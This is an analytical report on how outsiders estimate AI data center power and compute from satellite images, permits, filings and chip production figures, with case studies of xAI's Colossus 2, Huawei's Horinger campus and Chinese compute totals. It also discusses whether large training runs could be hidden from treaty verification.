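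The law center calls neighbors' noise complaints in November 2025 the first public sign that unpermitted turbines were running there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes earlier satellite images that show several turbines in place on September 8 and apparently connected by October 19. But analysts may buy or publish an image long after the satellite takes it, so the neighbors may still have been the first to tell the public.

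Mississippi's environmental regulator already knew about xAI's Colossus 2 turbines in July 2025, when it wrote that it expected them to be "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on trailers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). It therefore required no air permit, so outsiders again had no permit file from which to count the turbines.

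Reporters flew a thermal drone over Southaven in January 2026. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines were running. State records showed that xAI had used 18 of them since November, which is consistent with the footage, because a drone shows only the turbines running at that moment. Later counts were higher:

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Basis |
|---|---|---|
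| Late January 2026 | 27, of which 15 were running | Floodlight's drone footage |
| April 7, 2026 | At least 27 | Lawsuit by the civil rights group NAACP |
| April 2026 | 33 | Campaign groups' belief, as reported by Cleanview |
| After the lawsuit | 46 | Regulator's count, as reported by Cleanview |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | Cleanview's count from satellite images |

Timing probably explains much of this conflict. The Southern Environmental Law Center says xAI added six turbines in March, which would raise the total from 27 to 33. Cleanview lists 19 additions between March and May, which would raise it from 27 to 46. Dates can also be wrong. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) says xAI installed 59 turbines in July, but Cleanview had counted that many two months earlier.

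Cooling equipment helps check the April figures. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 490 MW of IT power on April 6, which would require about 590 MW for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.2. The site had no utility power, and its 27 turbines, according to the lawsuit, had a capacity of at least 495 MW. If Epoch AI's estimate is about right, the site probably had more than 27 turbines by then.

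In March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines with a total capacity of about 1.2 GW. xAI had installed none of them by May, so the permit covered none of the 59 turbines visible that month. An analyst who compared only the two counts could easily have concluded, wrongly, that 18 were unauthorized. A federal judge ruled on October 30 that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, and let the lawsuit continue.

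### Musk's gigawatt claim

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt-scale computing cluster and would reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. Epoch AI replied on January 19 that the site had too little cooling to run the advertised 550,000 Blackwell GPUs (Nvidia's B200 generation) at full power, even in winter. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) puts the cooling capacity at about 350 MW. At 2.05 kilowatts each, 550,000 B200s would need over 1.1 GW of IT power, about three times the cooling capacity.

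Epoch AI was also too optimistic. In November 2025 it forecast that the site would pass 1 GW of facility power in February, but it later moved the date to May.

SpaceX later gave more exact figures in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The first cluster had about 110,000 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", and the second had 110,000 processors and 220 MW. The next expansion was to add at least 220,000 processors and over 400 MW. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the GPU servers, so it adds 14% for other IT equipment. It then uses satellite images to date each stage.

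| Date of image | IT power | Facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2026 | 239 MW | 287 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 MW | 588 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 MW | 1,135 MW |

On these figures, the site passed 1 GW of facility power between early April and mid-June. That fits Epoch AI's revised forecast and means Musk's announcement was at least 11 weeks early. The June estimate depends partly on SpaceX's own plan, but two other methods gave similar results. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power, and the turbines about 900 MW.

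The filing's processor numbers add up to 440,000 by June. Cleanview gives roughly 550,000, the number xAI had advertised, so Cleanview's count may include chips xAI had not yet installed. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 550,000 B200s would need about 1.35 GW, slightly more than the 1.3 GW of turbines Cleanview counted in May.

### No buildings at Project Matador

Satellite images can also disprove a claim about construction. In April 2026 Cleanview investigated Project Matador, a data center campus planned by Fermi America. Fermi claimed on its website that it had completed the first stage of construction. Satellite images showed that it had not begun putting up any of the data center buildings, and images from different months showed no progress.

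The images may not prove the statement literally false, because "first stage" could have meant preparing the ground, but they do show that no data centers were going up, contrary to the impression it gave. This conclusion is firmer than most estimates of power because it requires no model of cooling or chips. A single-story building the size of one at Abilene would cover more than 400 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image, and an analyst who knew the location would almost certainly notice it.

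A finished shell is harder to interpret because it may contain no servers. Observation is therefore especially good at exposing false claims of progress at a known outdoor site. It could not have shown as easily that Fermi was making no progress elsewhere, such as in ordering equipment or finding a tenant.

### The investigators and their interests

These groups look for different things, which helps explain why lawyers counted turbines while Epoch AI counted cooling units.

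| Investigator | Aim | Main methods | What the public can see | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Track the growth of AI computing | Satellite images, permits, company figures, cooling and chip models | Free data and a published method | Nonprofit that also offers custom research and advice |
| SemiAnalysis | Forecast the industry for clients | Property records, permits, records requests, power data, satellite images | Some articles and rankings, but not the full model | Sells the model |
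| Cleanview | Track energy and data center projects | Permits, utility filings, satellite images | Selected findings | Sells access to its tracker |
| Newsrooms such as Floodlight | Expose hidden or harmful activity | Interviews, records requests, drones | Articles and selected footage | Want stories that matter to readers |
| Campaign groups such as the Southern Environmental Law Center | Enforce pollution law | Records requests, flights, expert studies | Selected images and legal arguments | Want to win their cases |

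Readers can use the S-1 figures to repeat Epoch AI's conversion from server power to IT power. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* predicted that xAI's capacity for a single training cluster would overtake that of Meta and Anthropic by the third quarter of 2025, but the exact figures are available only in SemiAnalysis' paid model. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that this model tracks 5,000 facilities and uses computer vision to read satellite images faster. The model is much broader than Epoch AI's database but harder for outsiders to verify.

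Commercial and political interests probably affect which sites people investigate and which results they publish more than they affect the accuracy of the findings. Cleanview, for example, described its Matador and Amazon findings while promoting its tracker. The law center had a reason to emphasize xAI's turbines, yet the campaign groups' count at Southaven was lower than the regulator's.

Investigators who agree can also be less independent of each other than they appear. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst used Epoch AI's annotated images of Colossus 1 and had worked on that project herself. The MacArthur Foundation's *Unpermitted Turbines Fueling AI Data Centers and Polluting Communities* lists Floodlight and the law center as grantees. The two groups' thermal images are still separate evidence, because the groups used different aircraft at different sites.

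### Why two trackers ranked different sites first

At the start of 2026, SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI disagreed about which AI sites were the largest. According to Data Center Richness, SemiAnalysis ranked two groups of Google data centers at the top, one around Omaha and the other around Columbus, Ohio. Epoch AI found that Amazon's New Carlisle site was the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

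The main cause was how each tracker defined a site. SemiAnalysis combined campuses that fast networks could join for training, while Epoch AI's 10-kilometer rule of thumb generally keeps them separate. The Google groups also included ordinary cloud computing. SemiAnalysis estimated that the Columbus sites exceeded 1 GW, with only about 500 MW used for AI.

SemiAnalysis's approach is better for estimating the largest training run a company could attempt, and Epoch AI's is better for estimating demand on a local grid. Even if a tracker's power estimates are perfect, the size of each entry in its list depends on where it draws that entry's boundary.

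Rankings also depend on when a tracker updates its data. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed New Carlisle first, at 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. A few days later, it had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and ranked it first. xAI could not have installed 300 MW of equipment in that time, so the timing of the jump mostly reflects when Epoch AI revised its estimate.

### How much of the world's AI computing is covered

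Epoch AI also estimates how much its database leaves out:

coverage = AI computing capacity at sites in the database / AI computing capacity deployed worldwide

Epoch AI estimates its database's coverage by comparing the total H100 equivalents (H100e) at the listed sites with a world total based on its chip sales data. When the database launched in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, out of roughly 15 million worldwide. Epoch AI gave the coverage as about 15%. By September 16, 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world total.

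The rise to 45% by November 6 is much too small to mean anything by itself, since the 90% confidence interval runs from 30% to 78%. The interval is wide because both numbers in the calculation are uncertain. The estimate of computing capacity at the sites is too low if their chips are newer than Epoch AI assumes, and the estimate of total capacity in use is too high if many of the chips sold are still in warehouses. Either error would make coverage look lower than it is.

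Many of the sites missing from Epoch AI's dataset are probably small, and Epoch AI says that data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing. The dataset also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, even though their owners may have installed AI chips since. Other sites are missing because no news story, rumor or existing database mentions them. Most of the covered sites are in the United States, although Epoch AI includes smaller ones abroad to make coverage more even.

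A gigawatt campus in Texas, with its permits, turbines and local reporters, is much more likely to be in the database than a 50 MW hall in a country that publishes few records. The 45% coverage figure is therefore not the chance that any given data center is included.

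## Observing data centers in China and other restricted places

Much of the evidence about Colossus came from an American utility, public records, company filings, and aircraft that could get close to the turbines. Researchers studying a data center in China have little evidence of this kind. They rely more on satellite images, government notices, tenders, Chinese-language news, and estimates of how many chips the country makes and imports.

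### What can replace permits

For American sites, Epoch AI checks its image-based estimates against permits and company statements. Chinese local governments also approve and inspect projects, and they publish some of the results. An inspection notice may show when a building passed, and an investment approval or tender may list the chips a company wants, which a satellite image cannot show. But planned projects often aren't built, so analysts still need images to check for construction.

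The Chinese government has narrowed the search for data centers by steering much of the country's new computing toward its less populated west, under a program called East Data, West Computing. Taipei Times (2026) reports that companies have built dozens of data centers in the southwestern province of Guizhou, including a complex it calls Huawei's largest. The newspaper describes the complex as town-like, so an analyst who looked only for huge flat roofs might not recognize it. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports 633 large and hyperscale data centers in China in 2023, but that number doesn't show which ones have AI chips.

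### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's main alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus near Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, had 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s in August 2026.

Work began on the campus's three zones in October 2023. Epoch AI excluded the North Zone because its cooling capacity did not suggest AI servers. In the other two zones, it counted and measured the cooling units and converted the results to megawatts, as it does for American sites. According to Xataka, a Spanish technology site that summarized the analysis, the estimate was 286 MW for four buildings with dense cooling.

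Epoch AI compared the cooling-based estimate of 286 MW with the capacities of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The estimate is 6% below the first and 24% above the second. These comparisons are useful because the two capacities don't depend on the cooling model, but they are only approximate. If the substation can deliver 304 MW in total, it could supply about 253 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2, which is less than the estimate. The generators may cover only part of the load.

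Some of the buildings' racks may also be empty, so Epoch AI multiplies their capacity by about 76%, the reported rack occupancy rate for the surrounding Horinger New Area. That reduces 286 MW to 217 MW, close to the 216 MW of IT power that Epoch AI expects once all four buildings are running. The three buildings running in August account for 170 MW of this.

The 76% is an average for a whole district, and Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier. The August estimate would be 224 MW and 107,000 H100e if their racks were full, or 112 MW and 53,000 H100e if they were half full. Observers can't tell how full the racks are from the substation and generators, because these too show only how much equipment the site could support.

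### When the buildings started running

Epoch AI used images to decide which buildings to include at each date. The main sign was colored fringes on moving fans.

| Date | Evidence | IT power counted as running |
|---|---|---|
| February 24, 2025 | Building 1 complete, Building 4 missing some cooling towers | None |
| June 11, 2025 | Fringes on some of Building 1's fans | 42 MW |
| March 5, 2026 | Vapor above Building 1, but none above Building 4 | 42 MW |
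| May 12, 2026 | Fringes on some of Building 4's fans, and cars parked in front | 87 MW |
| August 18, 2026 | Fringes on some of Building 5's fans | 170 MW |

The March image is especially informative because the two buildings were in the same weather. A lack of vapor is often weak evidence that a tower is idle, but the vapor over Building 1 showed that working towers could produce a visible cloud that day. A crane also still stood over Building 4.

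These dates mark the first visible signs of operation, so the real start may have been earlier. Building 1 could have begun running up to three and a half months before the June image. The images also don't show how hard the servers were working. Epoch AI counts a building's whole estimated IT power once images show fans moving on part of it.

Images alone did not show when Building 2 was finished, so Epoch AI used a Chinese local government notice to estimate its start date. In June 2026, the building looked structurally complete but still had construction equipment around it. The local government later announced that the building had gone through a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23. Epoch AI took this to mean structural completion and allowed three months for installing servers, which gives a start date in late December. If the filing covered more than the structure, the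 building could have started operating sooner.

Building 6 is harder to forecast because it was still under construction in August. Epoch AI expects it to start operating in February 2028, based on how long earlier Horinger buildings took and on a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus. Epoch AI bases the building's size on a report that it can support 100,000 accelerators, and again assumes 76% occupancy.

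### From Huawei's power to Huawei's chips

No image shows which Ascend chips are inside. Xataka says Epoch AI inferred the mix from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. Epoch AI estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, which works out to about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the cooling | 286 MW in four buildings | Images and the cooling model |
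| Select running buildings | Three of the four | Images of fans, vapor and cars |
| Adjust for empty racks | 170 MW | Reported occupancy of the district |
| Infer the chips | 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs | Huawei's sales and an assumed delay |
| Convert to computing capacity | 81,000 H100e | Published peak speeds |

Figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* provide a check on the conversion. They imply about 0.77 H100e per 910C and 0.34 per 910B, which gives a total of about 83,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's estimate. If all 113,000 chips were 910Bs, the total would be only about 38,000 H100e. It is fairly safe to assume that Huawei fills its own buildings with its own chips, but the total depends heavily on the split between generations.

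Horinger's estimated computing capacity is 7% of the 1.112 million H100e that Epoch AI listed for Colossus 2 in August, and its IT power is 18% of the 946 MW listed. The gap in computing is wider because Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 0.85 at Colossus 2. An outsider who compared only the sites' cooling equipment would therefore overestimate Horinger's computing capacity relative to Colossus 2 by a factor of about two and a half.

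### VNET's campus in Ulanqab

The Chinese data center operator VNET has a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, with a larger estimated capacity than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e in four operating buildings, but the evidence that they are operating is weaker than for Horinger. Epoch AI dated their completion from images, then assumed that servers would take three months to install. It did not cite moving fans or vapor.

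Three months is a reasonable assumption for some buildings, but not all. Horinger's Building 5 looked almost complete in May 2026 and was running by August. Building 4 was complete except for several cooling towers in February 2025, but Epoch AI did not count it as operational until May 2026. At Ulanqab, five buildings had chillers in February 2025, before any of them had a finished roof. Analysts could therefore estimate the buildings' size sooner than usual, but the chillers were not a sign that the site was nearly ready.

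Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the possible owner and user of the chips, but labels both roles "speculative". Because the owner and user are uncertain, the type of chip is less certain than at Horinger. Epoch AI assumes Ascend 910Cs. If the buildings had Nvidia B200s, the same power could supply about 270,000 H100e, more than twice its estimate.

Estimates of Huawei's production provide a rough check. Reaching 123,000 H100e would take about 160,000 910Cs at 0.77 H100e each. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts 2025 shipments of the 910C at 653,000, so this one campus would have received about a quarter of them. That is possible for a company as large as ByteDance, but the large share is also reason to suspect that some racks are empty or contain other chips.

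VNET has said that the campus is oriented toward large language models and handles training-related requests. This statement is better evidence of the campus's purpose than anything in the images, but it doesn't show that a large training run has taken place there.

### Gigawatt sites reported by unnamed people

The Chinese AI developer Z.ai has reportedly finished a 1 GW data center, equipped it with only Chinese chips and switched part of it on. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* attributes this to a Bloomberg report that relied on one unnamed person. The person said the site would train Z.ai's GLM models, but did not give its location, cost, construction schedule or chip supplier. Without a location, outsiders cannot buy a satellite image to check the claim.

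Outsiders can still test whether the claim is plausible. Tom's Hardware infers from Z.ai's earlier models that the chips are probably Huawei's. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt of IT power would supply about 670,000 chips. If the gigawatt included cooling and other overhead, at a peak PUE of 1.4, it would supply about 475,000. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025.

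Z.ai therefore probably had not filled a gigawatt site with them. The source also said that Z.ai has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. A cluster of 10,000 would need only about 15 MW. The report is easier to believe if the gigawatt is the site's electrical capacity and most of the halls are empty.

Reports about DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, give outsiders slightly more to check. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* places the company's planned 1 GW site in Ulanqab, with partial operation possible in late 2027 or early 2028. This also comes from unnamed people, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it, but analysts can look for a building site in Ulanqab for more than a year before the first servers are due.

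TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there for inference and has no current plans to use them for training. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so 160,000 would be about half of that year's production. At roughly half an H100 each, they would provide about 80,000 H100e, almost the same as Horinger's capacity in August.

### Plans for Nvidia chips in Xinjiang

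Documents can reveal which chips a company hopes to use before the building is visible. In 2025 Bloomberg reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings for data centers in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai. It found plans to use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s across 39 projects. American export controls restricted the sale of these chips to China at the time. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) reports that local governments had approved the projects in the last quarter of 2024.

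About 70% of the planned computing capacity was for one state-backed complex in Yiwu County. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* converts this to about 80,500 chips, which would need roughly 119 MW of IT power at 1.48 kilowatts each. The energy company Nyocor planned a smaller project with 625 servers of eight H100s each, starting with 250 servers. The Decoder's *Bloomberg* says Nyocor planned to lease the first group to the Chinese company Infinigence AI.

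By June 2025 at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won contracts to provide AI computing. This showed that some plans were progressing, but not that any restricted chips had arrived. The documents did not explain how the companies would get the chips, and Bloomberg found no direct evidence of a central buyer.

People familiar with American investigations and the Chinese black market doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000 advanced chips. American officials estimated at the time that China had about 25,000 restricted chips. Later estimates of smuggling, including Epoch AI's, are far higher, so this objection now looks weaker, but they don't show that the chips are in Xinjiang. Images could show whether the Yiwu complex has enough cooling for 119 MW, but not whether it houses restricted chips or Huawei chips, which could use the same cooling.

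### A serial number in Shanghai

Bloomberg found more specific evidence in November 2026. The company Shanghai Shuoyao had used computing equipment as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan, and the lender's filings gave one rack's serial number. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which matched it to a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips, made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that the rack was at a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American authorities are investigating.

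A second company had described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Lenders have a financial reason to confirm that collateral exists, so these records are stronger evidence than a plan to buy chips. They are not conclusive, though, because a genuine serial number may be on the wrong machine. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that conspirators moved labels from real servers to replicas.

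The filings also reveal almost nothing about scale. Local media say the Shanghai site could house up to 800,000 servers, while one rack has only 72 chips. An image could help estimate the site's power, but it would not show how much of that power goes to Nvidia's chips.

### Ajman and Johor

Outsiders have similar problems in other countries with few public permits. The Federation of American Scientists studied Khazna's data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, using company announcements and free public images. These were enough to cast doubt on Khazna's claim in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete.

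The earliest image, from May 2024, showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units. Khazna announced the project that October. Without the announcement, an analyst would have had little reason to connect the yards with a data center, especially since a housing development was under construction next to them.

The schedule was doubtful even without images. Khazna promised to finish within 15 months, but most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Counted from October 2024, that range is April 2026 to April 2027, which includes Khazna's revised date of December 2026 for the first phase.

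Applying American averages abroad can also cause errors. Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total, on a footprint of 100,000 square meters. That is 1,000 watts per square meter. The average that Guidi and colleagues found for large American data centers would have given an estimate of 160 MW.

The Federation of American Scientists shows an April 2025 image of AirTrunk's data center in Iskandar Puteri, in the Malaysian state of Johor. The large fans on its cooling towers are clearly visible, so an analyst could estimate the site's capacity in the usual way.

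Telling whether the site is running may be harder than at Horinger because a visible vapor cloud is less likely to form in a hot climate. Suppose a tower emits saturated air at 35 °C when the outside air is at 30 °C and 80% humidity. An equal mixture of the two has a vapor pressure of about 45 hectopascals, below its saturation point of 49, so no cloud appears. Moving fans or a thermal image would be more useful there.

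The cooling towers also don't show who rents the computers, which matters in Johor because Chinese companies use data centers there. ChinaTalk calls a Johor cluster used by ByteDance and Oracle the largest uncertainty in its estimate of the computing Chinese companies can access abroad.

### Gaps in images and records

A foreign satellite can photograph a site without the local government's permission, but outsiders rarely get high-resolution images as often as they would like. Epoch AI's Horinger timeline covers almost three years and includes seven high-resolution images. The Ulanqab page has four, the latest from May 6, 2026, almost six months before Epoch AI updated the page. Free Sentinel-2 images can show new roofs in the gaps between high-resolution images, but not moving fans.

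The Federation of American Scientists notes that older images are easier to obtain than new ones. This makes public images better for reconstructing how a site was built than for checking whether it is currently running. Google Earth's free images also appear at irregular intervals, without their exact resolution listed. Satellite companies need government licenses, so a government could restrict what they sell.

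Chinese records may become less useful as investigators draw attention to them. The Xinjiang documents named restricted chips, but the publicity gave companies a reason to leave such details out. Some revealing records, such as the Shanghai filings, were still available in late 2026. Those filings were loan records, which people looking for data centers might not think to search.

### How much computing China has

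Researchers can also start with the national total, which limits how much the sites combined could hold. ChinaTalk estimated this total by adding up four sources.

| Source of computing | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 H100e | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 H100e | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 H100e | 560,000–1,100,000 |
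| Remote access to other countries | 1,026,000 H100e | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without remote access, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.82 million, very close to the 1.78 million implied by Epoch AI's figures. The agreement is partly coincidental, because ChinaTalk's estimate is higher for legal and Chinese-made chips (1.36 million against Epoch AI's 1.12 million) but lower for smuggled chips.

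A single case can change the smuggling estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents after news of the Supermicro charges.

A second ChinaTalk writer independently estimated how much computing China needs to train and run its models, and also reached about 2.8 million. The agreement makes a very large error less likely, but both writers had to make broad assumptions. ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right within an order of magnitude.

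Remote access is the most uncertain part of this total. It makes up more than a third here, while another ChinaTalk article puts it at about a fifth of Chinese companies' computing capacity. ChinaTalk argues that delays over long distances probably make remotely accessed chips unsuitable for large training runs. A reader objected that legal limits on exporting data are a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right that delays matter less, because a run at a single foreign site needs little traffic with China once the data has arrived.

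Estimates of domestic production agree more closely. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both put Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 chips. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output measured in computing power. That forecast depends on how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei can make, stockpile or smuggle.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, is more pessimistic about Huawei. It says that even if Huawei's output grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. That implies a starting point below 0.5%, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure even if Nvidia grows quickly. All these comparisons use the chips' rated speeds, and ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both caution that Huawei's chips may perform worse in practice.

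Official Chinese figures do not resolve the disagreement. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if it was measured with 16-bit numbers, which is near the independent estimates for chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if it was measured with 8-bit numbers. Hanso reports an earlier national target of 300,000 petaFLOPS for 2025, but that target used 32-bit numbers and covered computing in general, so it cannot show whether the figure in the speech is 16-bit or 8-bit.

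## Whether a large training run could be hidden

National totals do not show where the chips are. Most of the chips missing from Epoch AI's database are probably in ordinary data centers, but a company or government could have hidden some. It could also hide a training run inside a known data center. An undeclared site is the harder problem for an international agreement, because inspectors can visit only the sites they know about.

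### The first task to fail

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping known data centers from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go only to known data centers, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They then ask how each task would change if better training methods reduced the computing needed for a violation.

In their analysis, the first two tasks are fairly feasible. Inspectors can monitor every chip in a known building, even if it holds only a few, and can cut the power if monitoring fails. New AI chips come from a handful of factories, which governments could watch or, in the worst case, stop. Finding hidden chips gets harder as sites get smaller, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings of that size to check.

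| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centers with at least this power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Large arrays of towers or chillers | No estimate | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 335 to 1,325 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | Between the figures above and below | 29 days | 289 days |
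| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners | 10,000 to 30,000 | 289 days | 8 years |

The times assume 40% utilization. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable for the sites in the first two rows if nobody is trying to hide them. The facility in the last row fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

Whether outsiders can help enforce an agreement therefore depends on the limit it sets. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a fixed amount, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A violator would need about 79,000 H100e to reach the highest limit in a year, but only 79 to reach the lowest. The proposal with the lowest limit would also require monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s. A cluster of that size needs about 24 kilowatts of IT power and is too small for any satellite to find.

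The ranking of the three tasks depends partly on generous assumptions. For known sites and new chips, Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments would accept permanent inspectors and, if necessary, a halt to production. They set aside legal and political obstacles, which could prevent those tasks before any technical limit does. Their argument is stronger as a claim about technology, because better monitoring of known chips does not reveal unknown ones.

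### Where the 10 MW figure comes from

The satellite detection limit is based on one test, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. With only four small data centers in the sample, a method that detects half of all such sites would still miss all four about one time in 16.

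The classifier's result above 10 MW may be too favorable because Clymer could score it only on buildings already known to be data centers. Searching a whole country is harder. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 industrial buildings would produce 1,000 false alarms, about as many as there are data centers above 10 MW in the world. The Federation of American Scientists also doubts that analysts could recognize even large sites without a lead.

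Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study, but they also argue that cooling equipment could help reveal a site. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, about 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A site with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square meters, so an array of towers there would look odd. Dry cooling weakens this clue, because many ordinary buildings have air-cooled chillers, but a 10 MW site would still need around ten of them, which is a lot for such a small building.

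The number of candidates is uncertain too. Both counts in the table come from *Compute at Scale*, a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which gives the range of 335 to 1,325 with only 70% confidence. The range is probably too low, because the data lacked many corporate and Chinese facilities and many large AI sites have opened since.

The amount of computing that 10 MW can power rises as chips improve, so a barely visible site can train larger models. That much IT power can run about 6,800 H100s or, at the efficiency of OpenAI's Abilene site, the equivalent of 12,300 H100s. At 40% utilization, the Abilene-efficiency site could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in about three months.

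### What hiding costs and what stays visible

These detection limits assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say that observers cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They consider the effects of active concealment highly uncertain.

Putting the computers underground would hide the halls, but not the air openings or water supply needed to remove their heat. The facility with 100,000 H100s in the earlier example needs about 178 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2. To remove that much heat with air that warms by 10 K, fans would have to move about 15,000 cubic meters of air per second. At 10 meters per second, that air would need 1,500 square meters of intake openings and the same area of exhaust openings. Evaporative cooling would instead use about 1.7 million gallons of water a day.

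Satellite images can also show digging. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, which used commercial images to identify new tunneling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Once an underground site is running, nearby sensors might detect the vibration of its fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a way to confirm a suspicion, because nobody can place such sensors everywhere.

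Disguising a training site as another kind of industrial facility may be cheaper. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and bitcoin mines can also draw large, steady loads. American officials have identified 137 bitcoin mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW. High power use alone would therefore prove little. But a smelter also receives ore and ships metal. If a supposed factory used 100 MW and shipped few goods, an observer already watching it would have a reason to ask for an inspection.

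*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* compares these options with putting a data center on the seabed. A cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents would need 75 to 100 sealed pods, each drawing about 2 MW, which is more than any independently confirmed underwater pod draws. By the paper's calculations, 150 MW of waste heat would warm the surface of very calm water by at least 0.7 °C, which exceeds the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C in the steadier ocean basins. But coastal currents would usually spread the heat too thinly for satellites to detect.

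Observers would have a better chance of detecting such a cluster during construction, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables it needs. The paper concludes that underground or disguised sites on land would be much easier to build and maintain, although they may be easier to find once running.

Repairs make a training site harder to hide. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Some failures don't need a technician, but people regularly have to clean or reseat optical connections and replace parts. A large hidden site would therefore need a steady supply of spare parts and a staff who could reveal its existence.

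Dividing a run among smaller sites makes each site harder to detect but gives observers more chances to find one. If a run used ten sites, and observers had an independent 20% chance of finding each, they would find at least one 89% of the time. Finding one site might not reveal the others or show that it was part of a larger run.

The evidence on how far developers could disperse training is mixed. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralized run at about 0.1% of frontier scale. It also cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. A government could hardly recruit that many devices in secret. But a few professionally run data centers are much easier to link than millions of phones, as Google's training runs across several regions showed.

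### Why adding signals helps less than it seems

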